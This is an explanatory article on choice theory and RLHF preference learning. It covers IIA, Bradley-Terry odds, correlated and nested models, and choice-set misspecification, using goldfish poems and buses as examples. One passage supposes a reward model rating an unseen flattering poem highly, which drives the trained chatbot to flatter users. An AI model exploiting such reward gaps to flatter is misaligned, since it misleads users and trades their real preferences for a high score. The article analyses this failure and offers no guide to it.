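# Whether human preferences collected over one set of options hold when more options are added

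## What it means for preferences to hold in a larger set of options

Preference learning means working out what people want from the choices they make. Economists use it to forecast which products or bus routes people will pick. Developers of AI chatbots show people a few possible replies, record which one each person likes best, and train the system towards replies of that kind. In both fields, the records cover only the options people were shown. Since the 1950s, choice theorists, who study how people pick from finite sets, have worked on whether such records still show what people prefer when new options are added. This problem comes up constantly in AI training because a chatbot can write far more replies than anyone will ever compare.

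### From comparisons to a chatbot

Lambert gives an example in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. Two chatbots are asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in rhyming couplets and describes the fish finding wonders in a small round bowl. The other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Neither is the correct answer, but most readers can say which they like better. Suppose three in four pick the rhyming poem, and developers train a chatbot on this choice and many thousands like it. The chatbot later answers the same request with a limerick, forty lines of verse, or a poem that compliments the user on a lovely idea, although nobody compared poems like these.

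The options a person can choose from on one occasion form a *menu*, which here holds two poems. A record of the menu and the choice is an item of *preference data*. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) represents each item as a set of messages, of any size, plus the one the person picked. Image generators often show several pictures at once, but Lambert reports that almost everyone uses pairs for training, with one reply labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels are relative, so if both replies are wrong, the chosen one is only the less wrong of the two.

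Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and a single reply into one number. In the last step, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The resulting system, which produces the replies, is called the *policy*. Most versions of the last step also include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which Xu and colleagues subtract from the expected reward.

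RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code directly, so preferences matter most for tone, clarity, style and other qualities that can't be checked this way.

People compare replies only in the second step. From then on the reward model stands in for their judgment.

### From scores to odds

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every option a score *s* and assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference of their scores:

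ln [P(A) / P(B)] = s(A) − s(B)

Solving for the probability gives

P(A) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))]

where exp(*x*) is the number *e* raised to the power *x*. If three in four people pick the rhyming poem A over the looser poem B, the odds are 3 to 1, and the scores must differ by ln 3, about 1.10. Only differences count, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Training works by trial and correction. For each comparison the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person actually made. A model that gave the chosen poem a 75% chance has a loss of 0.29, while one that gave it 25% has a loss of 1.39, and the training algorithm adjusts the scores to bring the total down.

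Suppose a third poem, C, loses to B by 2 to 1. If C has a score of 0, then B has 0.69 and A has 1.79. The formula then sets the odds of A over C at 6 to 1, although nobody has compared the two poems. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, call this the product rule, because the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C.

For a menu M of any size the formula becomes

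P(A from M) = exp(s(A)) / [sum of exp(s(j)) over every option j in M]

Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. When all three poems are available, the exponentials are 6, 2 and 1, so the formula predicts shares of 67%, 22% and 11%.

There are two well-known ways to derive the softmax. Train (2012), in *Logit*, recounts that the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an assumption about the choice probabilities themselves. The economist Daniel McFadden later derived it from utility maximization, as the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on his work explains. In his derivation, each person picks the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility is common to everyone with the same observed characteristics, and part is particular to the person and hidden from the analyst. If the hidden parts are independent across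 options and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the share of people choosing each option matches the softmax exactly. Independence is a strong assumption, since someone who likes one limerick for reasons the analyst cannot see probably likes the next one for the same reasons.

### Constant odds, and how to measure departures from them

Luce's assumption is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Xu and colleagues state it as the condition that, for any two options x and y, the ratio P(x) / P(y) is the same on every menu that contains both. In the example, the ratio of A to B is 3 to 1 whether the menu has only those two poems, also includes C, or includes five hundred others. The softmax always has this property because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio.

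IIA requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when a third option, C, is added. This is stricter than the informal version people often give, that a third option should not change anyone's preference between the first two. If adding C lowers the odds of A over B from 3:1 to 2:1, IIA fails even though most people still prefer A.

The *log-odds shift* measures the size of a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) take the log-odds of A over B on the menu {A, B, C} and subtract the log-odds on {A, B}. The result is zero if IIA holds. If adding C lowers the odds of A over B from 3:1 to 2:1, the shift is ln 2 − ln 3, or about −0.41. The sign shows whether A or B gained relative to the other.

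The researchers tested a hosted software service called Jev, which takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They measured the log-odds of the correct label against its strongest wrong rival, then added one more label to the list. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which took at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about 1.2. These results don't show how far people's odds move. Jev often gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so a raw shift is almost never exactly zero. To account for this, the researchers ran every list twice and subtracted the disagreement between the repeats from the squared shift. Noise matters just as much in a survey of a few hundred people, because chance alone will move the odds a little between any two groups.

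Bakshi and colleagues use a variant in which the third option is replaced, so the menu stays at three. One reason is to limit the effect of careless judges, who sometimes pick a position on the screen regardless of what is there. Their choices pull all the shares towards equality, which can look like a response to the new option. Using a replacement of similar strength removes most of this effect. They needed their own experiment because the large public record they were studying came from Chatbot Arena, a site that shows voters only two answers at a time. Votes on pairs can test the product rule but not IIA, which is a claim about what happens when the menu changes.

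### Three questions about a larger set

To say that preferences "hold" when options are added can mean several things, and it helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Do people still rank the old options the same way?
2. Do the old data predict how choices spread over the larger menu?
3. Does the reward model score the added options as people would?

The odds between two options can shift considerably without changing their ranking. A leads B by 1.10 on the log-odds scale, so a shift of −0.41 leaves A ahead, and only a shift beyond −1.10 puts B in front. On one set of banking queries, an ordinary added label changed Jev's top choice in only 5 to 6% of cases, even though the odds shifted throughout. The ranking is much easier to reverse when the choice is close. If A wins only 52% of the time, its lead is 0.08, and a shift of Jev's usual size toward B erases it. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete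 Choice Modeling*, warns that the value people put on an option can depend on how many alternatives they see and in what order, so values from one setting should be applied to another with care.

Predicting the share of choices each option gets is harder. A forecast of 67%, 22% and 11% requires both unchanged odds between A and B and a correct score for C, and IIA only guarantees the unchanged odds. Betancourt shows that an analyst who assumes IIA can calculate the shares on any smaller menu from those on the full one, but must specify how a new option compares with the existing ones before adding it. A 3 to 1 preference for A over B doesn't indicate whether C will take 1% of the choices or 90%. The forecast can also be wrong even if the ranking holds. A lightly reworded copy of B would probably take its share mostly from B, so A would stay on top by a wider margin than the formula allows.

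The reward model can score a new option wrongly even if it has learned the recorded preferences perfectly and they still hold. Suppose people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 in every set of options tested, and the reward model has learned this. It then gives a score of 4.0, higher than A's or B's, to a new poem that flatters the user. People would rank this poem below both. Adding it doesn't change their preference for A over B, but training pushes the policy towards high scores, so the policy writes the flattering poem.

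How much each question matters depends on the use. A company that wants to know how often users will pick each of four images needs the right spread of choices. For a chatbot that returns one reply, it matters more that the best reply gets the highest score. But a reward model with the right order and the wrong gaps still produces a somewhat different chatbot, because training penalizes drifting from the starting model. If that penalty has weight 1 relative to the reward, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by exp(s(A) − s(B)). A gap of 1.10 triples those odds, and a gap of 0.69 doubles them.

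### Options on the screen and options within reach

"Adding options" can refer to two different changes. A designer can put a third poem on the screen, so that the person choosing has more poems to pick from. Or further training can make the policy able to write limericks, while each user still sees one poem and doesn't know about the others. Betancourt calls everything that could be available the choice set, and calls what a chooser can pick from in a given decision a choice subset.

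IIA and the log-odds shift concern the options shown to a person. Showing more options may change how the person judges A and B. When the policy can produce a wider range of replies but people are shown no more options than before, they have no new reason to judge A and B differently. The risk is then almost entirely that the new replies are scored wrongly.

A standard reward model scores one reply at a time, so the difference between its scores for A and B stays the same whatever other replies are available. Rajput and colleagues saw this in a second program, Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then converts the scores to shares. Adding a label moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. Constant odds in a reward model therefore result from its design and are not evidence that people's odds are constant too. Xu and colleagues argue that people's odds are not constant, at least for text,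 because almost any message has others that mean virtually the same thing.

Both kinds of addition arise when developers collect data, because the replies that people compare have to come from some policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which replies that policy supplied. Developers generally try to collect comparisons on replies from the model they are currently training or its close relatives. Lambert considers this important for good results, though he says the public evidence for it is thin. Each round of training also changes the policy's replies, so the replies that developers need compared keep changing.

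Most of these problems do not arise in an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF. In the textbook election, the candidates are few and fixed, every voter can rank all of them, and the rule only has to pick a winner. In RLHF, each person sees a small sample of an unlimited set of possible replies, and the result has to be a function that can score any reply, including ones no one has seen.

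People can't compare every possible reply. Even if a poem had only 100 words, each from a list of 1,000, there would be 10^300 possible poems. A reward model therefore has to score replies by features they share. Dai and Fleisig use a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Suppose the goldfish poems in the data run from four to twelve lines, and people slightly prefer longer ones, so each extra line adds 0.1 to the score. If the model extends that trend in a straight line, a forty-line poem scores 2.8 higher than a twelve-line one, which means predicted odds of 16 to 1 that people prefer it. They might, but the data include no comparisons with poems that long. Real reward models learn their own features, but they face the same difficulty.

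## What choices from small menus can determine about larger ones

The records have an obvious gap for poems far longer than any they include. They have a less obvious gap even when every poem has been compared with another, because people saw the poems two at a time and a forecast of choices from the whole set has to come from those pairs. Whether the pairs are enough depends on how people choose and whether the analyst knows which options they were choosing from.

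### Random utility models

Economists and psychologists usually describe choice with a *random utility model*, in which a person picks the option on the menu that has the highest value, or utility, to them. These utilities differ between people, or between occasions for the same person. McFadden derived the softmax from one such model, which assumes that the unobserved parts of the utilities are independent across options. Other random utility models drop this assumption.

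A choice depends only on the order of the values, so *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2024) defines a random utility model as a set of rankings with a probability for each. A person whose ranking is A, B, C picks A from any menu that includes it, and B from {B, C}. Adding an option can therefore never raise another option's share, because anyone who picks a poem from three would also pick it over either of the other two alone.

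Even then, pairwise choices may not determine how often each option is chosen from a larger menu. Suppose voters split 50–50 on every pair of three poems, A, B and C. If half the voters rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, nobody picks A when all three are available. A gets 50% if half instead rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. The pairwise records are identical in the two cases, and both satisfy the product rule, since odds of 1:1 multiplied by 1:1 give 1:1. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) gives a general method for calculating upper and lower limits on unobserved choice frequencies. It uses linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. In this example, the limits for A are 0 and 50%.

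### What pairs determine under IIA

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) closes this gap. If the odds between two options are the same on every menu, an option's share of any menu follows from its pairwise odds:

P(A from M) = 1 / [1 + sum of the odds of j over A, for every other option j in M]

For the three goldfish poems, this is 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/6), the same 67% as before. In the 50–50 example, it is one third.

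People don't have to compare every pair. Five hundred poems make 124,750 pairs, but 499 pairs are enough if they link all the poems, because the odds multiply along the links. If the poems fall into two groups and nobody compares poems across them, the odds between the groups stay unknown. Error also accumulates over long chains. When 100 people judge a pair and split about evenly, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 0.2. Over a chain of 25 such pairs, the standard error grows to 1.0, and an error of that size multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7.

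*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) considers people who pick one item from each of two categories according to the multinomial logit. The limits it proves on the error in estimating their preferences do not depend on how many items people are offered in each category, so larger menus would not help much.

### Correlated tastes

Larger menus are needed when the values of the options are correlated. The nested logit, which sorts similar options into groups, allows one form of correlation. The more flexible *correlated probit* assumes that the values of all the options follow a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each option and a covariance for each pair. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more options, pairwise choices can never determine these means and covariances, because for any set of them,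 infinitely many others give the same choice probabilities for every pair.

Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. Each pair of options yields one number, the share of people who prefer the first. In the probit model, that share depends only on the difference between the two options' mean utilities, divided by the standard deviation of the difference in their utilities. Three options give three shares, but the model has four unknowns even after the analyst fixes the zero point and scale of utility, which don't affect choices. With ten options, there are 45 shares and 53 unknowns.

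The simplest case is the one in which all the means are equal. The difference between any two values is then symmetric around zero, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are, and no number of pairwise votes will reveal them. On a menu of three they do have an effect. For normal values with equal means, A's share is

P(A from {A, B, C}) = 1/4 + arcsin(*r*) / 2π

where *r* is the correlation between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. If all three values have the same variance and C is uncorrelated with the other two, the shares are as follows.

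| Correlation between A and B | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −0.9 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

When voters choose only between A and C, they pick each equally often, so the log-odds of A over C are zero. Adding B can shift those log-odds in either direction. If the same people like A and B, the two poems split those people's votes and C gains. With a correlation of 0.9 between liking A and liking B, the shift is −0.49. If people who like A tend to dislike B, most voters have a favorite among those two and C loses. With a correlation of −0.9, the shift is +0.36.

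Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices remove the ambiguity and that, together with the pairs, they determine all the means and covariances. If we take the share of people who pick B from {B, C} and subtract the share who pick B from all three poems, we get the share who rank the poems A, B, C, because these people prefer B to C but like A better than either. The same step gives the probability of each of the six possible rankings, and only one set of means and covariances fits them. With more than three options, the researchers solve each group of three separately, then use the pairs that different groups have in common to put all the results on one scale.

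The theorem's guarantee holds for a number of observations that grows with the square of the number of options. The paper proves that no method can do much better, since each pair has to appear together many times. The number of observations is also divided by the 24th power of the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. That probability is at most 1/6, so this division multiplies the number by at least 4.7 × 10^18. The theorem shows that menus of three contain the necessary information, but it gives no useful estimate of how many people a survey would need.

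The researchers also ran simulations in which they gave each model a simulated person's ranking of four options and had it predict which of two others the person would prefer. With equal means and strong correlations, the softmax model and a probit trained on pairs were each right 50% of the time, while a probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. On real data about films, jokes and sushi, best-of-three training improved the probit by 1 to 5 percentage points, but it was seldom better than the softmax model. Some items in these data are much more popular on average than others, and when that happens, the correlations add little to a prediction about a single pair.

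They matter more for deciding what to put on a menu. Using a survey in which every participant ranked the same kinds of sushi, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to choose the menu whose best item would be worth most to a random diner. For a menu of one, every model chose fatty tuna. For a menu of two, the softmax model added ordinary tuna, although a second kind of tuna does little for diners who dislike the first. The best-of-three probit paired fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion sharply and appeals more to people who care less for tuna. The probit trained on pairs chose fatty tuna and eel. The best-of-three probit's menus of two and three items included more people's favorite sushi, though this count ignores how much a diner minds getting a second choice.

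Menus of three are enough for the probit because means and pairwise covariances describe a normal distribution completely. Chierichetti and colleagues drop the assumption of normality and allow any random utility model. They prove that choices from menus of up to about √*n* options are necessary and sufficient to predict choices from every menu of *n* options within a small fixed error. An option wins a menu when it beats every other option on it. The probability of this is approximately a weighted sum of the probabilities that the option beats smaller groups of its rivals, which are its choice shares on smaller menus. The approximation requires groups of up to about √*n* options.

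When menus are much smaller than √*n*, even complete data can fail to show which of two options nearly everyone would pick from the whole set and which nearly nobody would. For 10,000 replies, √*n* is 100, far more than an annotator will read for one judgment. The mathematicians built these cases to be as hard as possible, and real tastes may be simpler. But the success of best-of-three choices depends on the normal distribution as well as on the extra data.

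### Which options did the person consider?

All these results assume that the analyst knows the menu. This is usually reasonable when two poems are on a screen, though an annotator who skims the second poem has in effect a menu of one. Some records of choices don't list the alternatives. A robot that watches someone cook, for example, sees one way of making the dish and has to assume what else the cook could have done.

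*Reward-rational choice*, a framework that Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020, treats all such behavior as a choice from a set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe its two parts. The *choice set* C contains everything the person could have done. A grounding function translates each possible choice into the course of action it stands for, so that the learner can calculate its reward. The person picks option *c* with probability

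P(*c* | θ, C) = exp(β *r*(*c*)) / [sum of exp(β *r*(*c*′)) over every option *c*′ in C]

Here θ stands for what the person wants, *r*(*c*) is the expected reward of *c* for someone who wants θ, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The formula is the softmax again, with β*r* as the score. The learner starts with a probability for each possible θ, multiplies it by the formula's value for the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The denominator includes the options the person passed over, so if the learner is wrong about them, it can draw the wrong conclusion even though the formula is right.

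Freedman and colleagues call this error *choice set misspecification* and illustrate it with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive, flashy pack and a cheap, plain pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

For example, suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to each of two types of shopper. When both packs are available, the first type picks the flashy pack three times in four, and the second picks the plain pack three times in four. The robot then sees a shopper buy the flashy pack. If both packs were on the menu, the probability that the shopper is the first type rises to 75%. If only the flashy pack was on the menu, both types would have bought it, so the probability stays at 50%.

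If the person chose an option outside the robot's assumed set, the robot could detect its mistake and fall back on safe behavior. The researchers therefore study mistakes that stay hidden. They classify these mistakes by whether the best option was available to the person or exists only in the robot's assumed set, and by how the assumed set differs from the real one. One of the six combinations is impossible, because an assumed set that is merely too small contains nothing the person lacked, so five classes remain.

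To compare them, the researchers simulated a robot in four 20-by-20 grids. It starts in one corner, gains reward for reaching the opposite one, and loses reward for each step and for crossing lava. The robot is given the value of the goal but has to learn the weights for steps and lava from a route a simulated person demonstrates. For each class and grid, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets. Each pair consisted of the routes open to the person and the routes the robot assumed were open. The person demonstrated the best available route. The robot then inferred the weights twice, once with each set, and planned a route from each estimate. *Regret* is the true reward the robot lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one, and is negative if the mistake helped.

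| Class | Best option | Robot's assumed set | Usual effect on confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Open to the person | Too small | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Open to the person | Too large | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Open to the person | Some routes missing, others wrongly included | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the robot's set | Too large | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
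| B3 | Only in the robot's set | Some routes missing, others wrongly included | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the averages reflect a minority of bad cases. In class B3, one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half the average over 24 cases.

Classes A1 and A2 mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can cancel. Suppose the person would make the same choice from the actual set as from the set the robot assumes, and that the two sets are equally likely to occur with their roles swapped. Then each mistake that loses some reward has an equally likely counterpart that gains the same amount, so the expected regret is zero. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced. For example, a robot that takes the shop's stock list as the menu will regularly assume too many options and hardly ever too few. The researchers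 also tested a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. This excluded a route that avoided the lava altogether, so the person demonstrated a long one that crossed it. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the safer route, and regret was 0.666.

The worst inferences occur when the person's choice is the worst item in the set of options the robot assumes they had. In one example, the person had two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set left out the rejected route and included shorter routes with less lava that weren't available to the person, so the chosen route was the longest in the set and crossed the most lava. The robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. When its set also included the rejected route, the robot correctly inferred that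 the person wanted to avoid lava, but it still inferred that they wanted long routes.

The researchers suggest assuming a large set of options when unsure, which makes this complete reversal less likely. That would not have helped with the peanuts, where the assumed set was already too large. For preference data, it is safer to record the options shown with each choice, because someone who picks the less wrong of two bad replies has not chosen it over a good reply they never saw.

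### Rewards written with certain options in mind

The same reasoning applies when people write down a reward instead of making choices. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because she expects none. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive straight through any lava it meets. The paper's method, inverse reward design, treats the reward she wrote as evidence about what she wants in the surroundings she had in mind.

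The method describes each route by a list of features φ, such as how much grass it crosses, and the route's reward is a weighted sum of them, *w* · φ. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that Alice's written reward produces in the training environment. She is more likely to write a given reward if it produces good routes by her true weights *w*\*:

P(written reward | *w*\*) is proportional to exp(β *w*\* · φ̃)

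The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she writes, and her true weight on lava has no effect on the formula. If the robot's initial guesses about each kind of terrain are independent, it learns about grass and dirt but stays as uncertain about lava as before. The robot then samples plausible weights and takes the route with the best worst case, which avoids the lava because some of the sampled weights make lava terrible.

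Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated grids, training on maps of dirt and grass and then adding 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw numerical features. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target, which hurt the literal robots' performance, and its output made the true weights harder to infer for the robots using the method.

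A robot that cautiously avoids everything its designer left out will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also requires knowing which surroundings the designer had in mind, just as reward-rational choice requires knowing the choice set. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as selecting a reward from a space of options, and its inference assumes that space is known.

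Another approach is to widen what the designer considers. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments and the designer responds with a reward for them. Since it isn't known where the robot will work, the system looks for environments that will reveal the most about the true weights. For the goldfish poems, this would mean noticing that no poem in the data flatters the reader, treating the weight on flattery as unknown, and asking people to compare some poems that do.

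### An AI that misreads the menu

Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study the reverse case, in which an observer tries to infer an AI system's preferences from its recommendations. The system may misread the menu. Asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, it might recommend one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly. In their model, the system replaces the menu S with an interpreted menu I(S) and recommends the option it ranks highest there. The basic model requires only that the interpretation be monotonic, meaning that if T contains every option in S, then I(T) contains every option in I(S).

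In this model, an observer needs choices from two menus to infer that the system prefers *x* to *y*. One choice of *x* is not enough, because *y* may be missing from the interpreted menu even when it is available. Suppose the system picks *y* from a small menu and *x* from a larger one that contains all the same options and more. Then *y* was in the interpreted small menu, so by monotonicity it was in the interpreted large one too, and the system must rank *x* above *y*. This rule often gives only part of the ranking. In one example with three options, the recommendations show that *x* ranks above *y*, but *z* could rank anywhere. All the recommendations can therefore suit the user even if the system's preferences differ from the user's.

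Misreading can also lead an observer to infer the wrong ranking. Suppose the system ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, but reads *x* as *y*, *y* as *z* and *z* as *x*. Given {*x*, *y*}, it reads {*y*, *z*} and recommends *y*. An observer who assumes it read the menu correctly will conclude that it prefers *y* to *x*. Menus with a single option reveal the misreading, because the system recommends *y* when offered only *x*. Kops and Tsakas prove that if the misreading is a consistent relabeling like this one, an observer can work out both the labels and the ranking from choices across all menus. But if the observer knows only that the recommended option is always on the menu, and can't assume monotonicity, the choices reveal nothing about the ranking.

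Monotonicity is a strong assumption about people because it implies that someone who notices an option on a small menu will still notice it whenever more options are added. The peanut shopper would notice the plain pack if it were alone on the shelf, but misses it beside the flashy one. An observer using the two-menu rule would see the shopper buy the plain pack from the small menu and the flashy pack from the larger one, and would wrongly infer that the shopper prefers the flashy pack.

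## Similar options take choices from each other

The peanut shopper's choices misled an observer because the shopper overlooked a pack. Even when people notice every option and their tastes stay the same, adding an option can change the odds that they choose one old option over another. This happens when the new option resembles one of the old options more than the other.

### The red bus and the blue bus

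The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's assumption in 1960. In his example, a person chooses between recordings of a Beethoven symphony and a Debussy suite, then finds a second, equally good recording of the Beethoven. Later writers replaced the recordings with buses. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) works through Debreu's example.

Suppose commuters split evenly between a car and a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus with the same route, times and fare. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds of car over blue bus stay at 1:1. The two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets one third. This would require a third of the drivers to switch to a bus because the company added one in a different color. More plausibly, the drivers keep driving and the bus riders split evenly between the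 buses, which gives 50% for the car and 25% for each bus.

The log-odds of choosing the car over the blue bus start at 0, and IIA predicts that they stay at 0 when the red bus is added. If the red bus takes all its riders from the blue one, the odds of car over blue bus rise to 2:1, which raises the log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69. Partial substitution raises them by between 0 and 0.69. The error in the IIA forecast grows with each identical bus added. With ten identical buses, IIA predicts that only 9% of commuters drive, while full substitution still predicts 50%.

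In text, it is easy to word the same option in different ways. Xu and colleagues imagine three messages that guess someone's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If all three have the same score, the softmax gives each a probability of one third. But if half of people prefer dogs and the other half prefer cats, the sensible forecast is 50% for "dog" and 25% each for "cat" and "feline".

The psychologist Amos Tversky called this pattern the *similarity effect*. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) lists it among three effects central to research on how added options alter choices.

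The most popular option can change too. In an example from *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), 60% of commuters choose a bus over the train, whatever the bus's color. When buses in three colors and the train are available, each bus gets 20% and the train gets 40%. The log-odds of the train over any one bus rise from −0.41 to +0.69, and the train becomes the most common choice although nobody has changed their mind. Here the pairwise records are the better guide to what people want, because a town that could run only one of the four services would disappoint 60% of commuters by picking the train.

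Whether two options are duplicates depends on what people care about. A red bus and a blue bus aren't duplicates if commuters care about color. Gul and colleagues therefore call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other leaves the shares of all other options unchanged. Options can also overlap in part. Suppose one airline flies to two cities, a second flies only to the first city, and a third only to the second. Half the travelers want each city, and none of them cares about the airline. The first airline gets 75% of travelers against either rival alone, so IIA predicts it will get 60% against both. It actually gets 50%, because the rivals serve different cities and together cover both, so the first airline splits the travelers to each city evenly with one rival.

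### Elimination by aspects

Tversky explained the similarity effect with a model he called *elimination by aspects*, which treats each option as a set of features, or aspects, and gives each aspect a weight. As Kohli and Jedidi describe it, the chooser randomly picks an aspect that some but not all of the options have, with probability proportional to its weight. The chooser then drops every option without that aspect and repeats these steps until one option is left.

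For the commuters, suppose "car" and "bus" each have a weight of 1, "red" has 0.1 and "blue" has 0.05. Against the car, the red bus is chosen with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52%, and the blue bus with probability 1.05/2.05, or 51%. By the product rule, the odds of red over blue should then be only 1.05 to 1. But when only the two buses are available, they share the "bus" weight, so the choice depends on color alone and the odds of red over blue are 2 to 1. With all three options available, the car gets 46.5% of choices, the red bus 35.7% and the blue bus 17.8%.

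Similarity therefore affects choices between two options as well as choices from larger menus. Near-duplicates split choices between them when a different option is also available. When people compare two near-duplicates directly, they choose the more popular one more often than you would expect from how each does against other options.

Kohli and Jedidi cite five experimental papers, published from 1958 to 1969, in which other options on the menu changed which of two options people chose more often. They also prove that elimination by aspects is a kind of logit model. Its choice probabilities follow if each aspect has an independent utility with a Gumbel distribution and the chooser always uses the most valuable remaining aspect next. However, analysts have seldom used elimination by aspects.

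### Nested logit

The *nested logit* is more common in economics. It puts similar options in a group, or nest, and gives each nest a *dissimilarity parameter* λ between 0 and 1. With the two buses in one nest and the car on its own, the car's share is

P(car) = exp(s(car)) / [exp(s(car)) + (exp(s(red)/λ) + exp(s(blue)/λ))^λ]

The buses split the rest by a softmax over their scores divided by λ. When λ is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax. As λ approaches 0, the second bus adds nothing to the nest unless it scores higher than the first. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire shows that when all the scores are equal, the buses' combined share falls from two thirds to one half as λ goes from 1 to 0.

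On a menu with only the two buses, the car's term disappears and λ divides the difference between the scores:

ln [P(red) / P(blue)] = (s(red) − s(blue)) / λ

When the only options are the car and one bus, λ cancels out. When both buses are offered, the same parameter controls both how lopsided the choice between them is and how strongly they draw riders from each other.

| λ | Red bus against blue bus, if red's score is 0.4 higher | Car's share with both buses, if all scores are equal | Log-odds shift of car over blue bus, if all scores are equal |
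|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 62% | 36% | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 41% | +0.35 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 48% | +0.62 |

*Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* notes that IIA still holds within a nest. Adding a green bus to the bus nest would change the odds between the car and either of the other buses, but not the odds between the red bus and the blue bus.

The analyst has to decide which options to group into nests. If the analyst fixes the nests in advance, pairwise choices can determine λ, because choices between options in the same nest are more lopsided than their scores imply. This is compatible with the proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot determine every correlation in the probit model, because the analyst's grouping adds information that the choices don't contain.

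### Votes between related chatbots

Successive versions of a chatbot are near-duplicates whose family ties are public, which makes them a good test of these models. Bakshi and colleagues used 1,799,991 votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, which gives each model one Bradley-Terry score. Before using any votes, they labeled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two generations from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

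ln [P(A) / P(B)] = *k* × (s(A) − s(B))

with *k* set to 1 for unrelated models and estimated separately for each kind of relation. The researchers call *k* decisiveness. In the nested logit it equals 1/λ. Their main analysis dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 other votes, which left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs.

| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | *k*, 2023–24 (95% interval) | *k*, 2025 |
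|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Two sizes | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

With a *k* of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against shared opponents.

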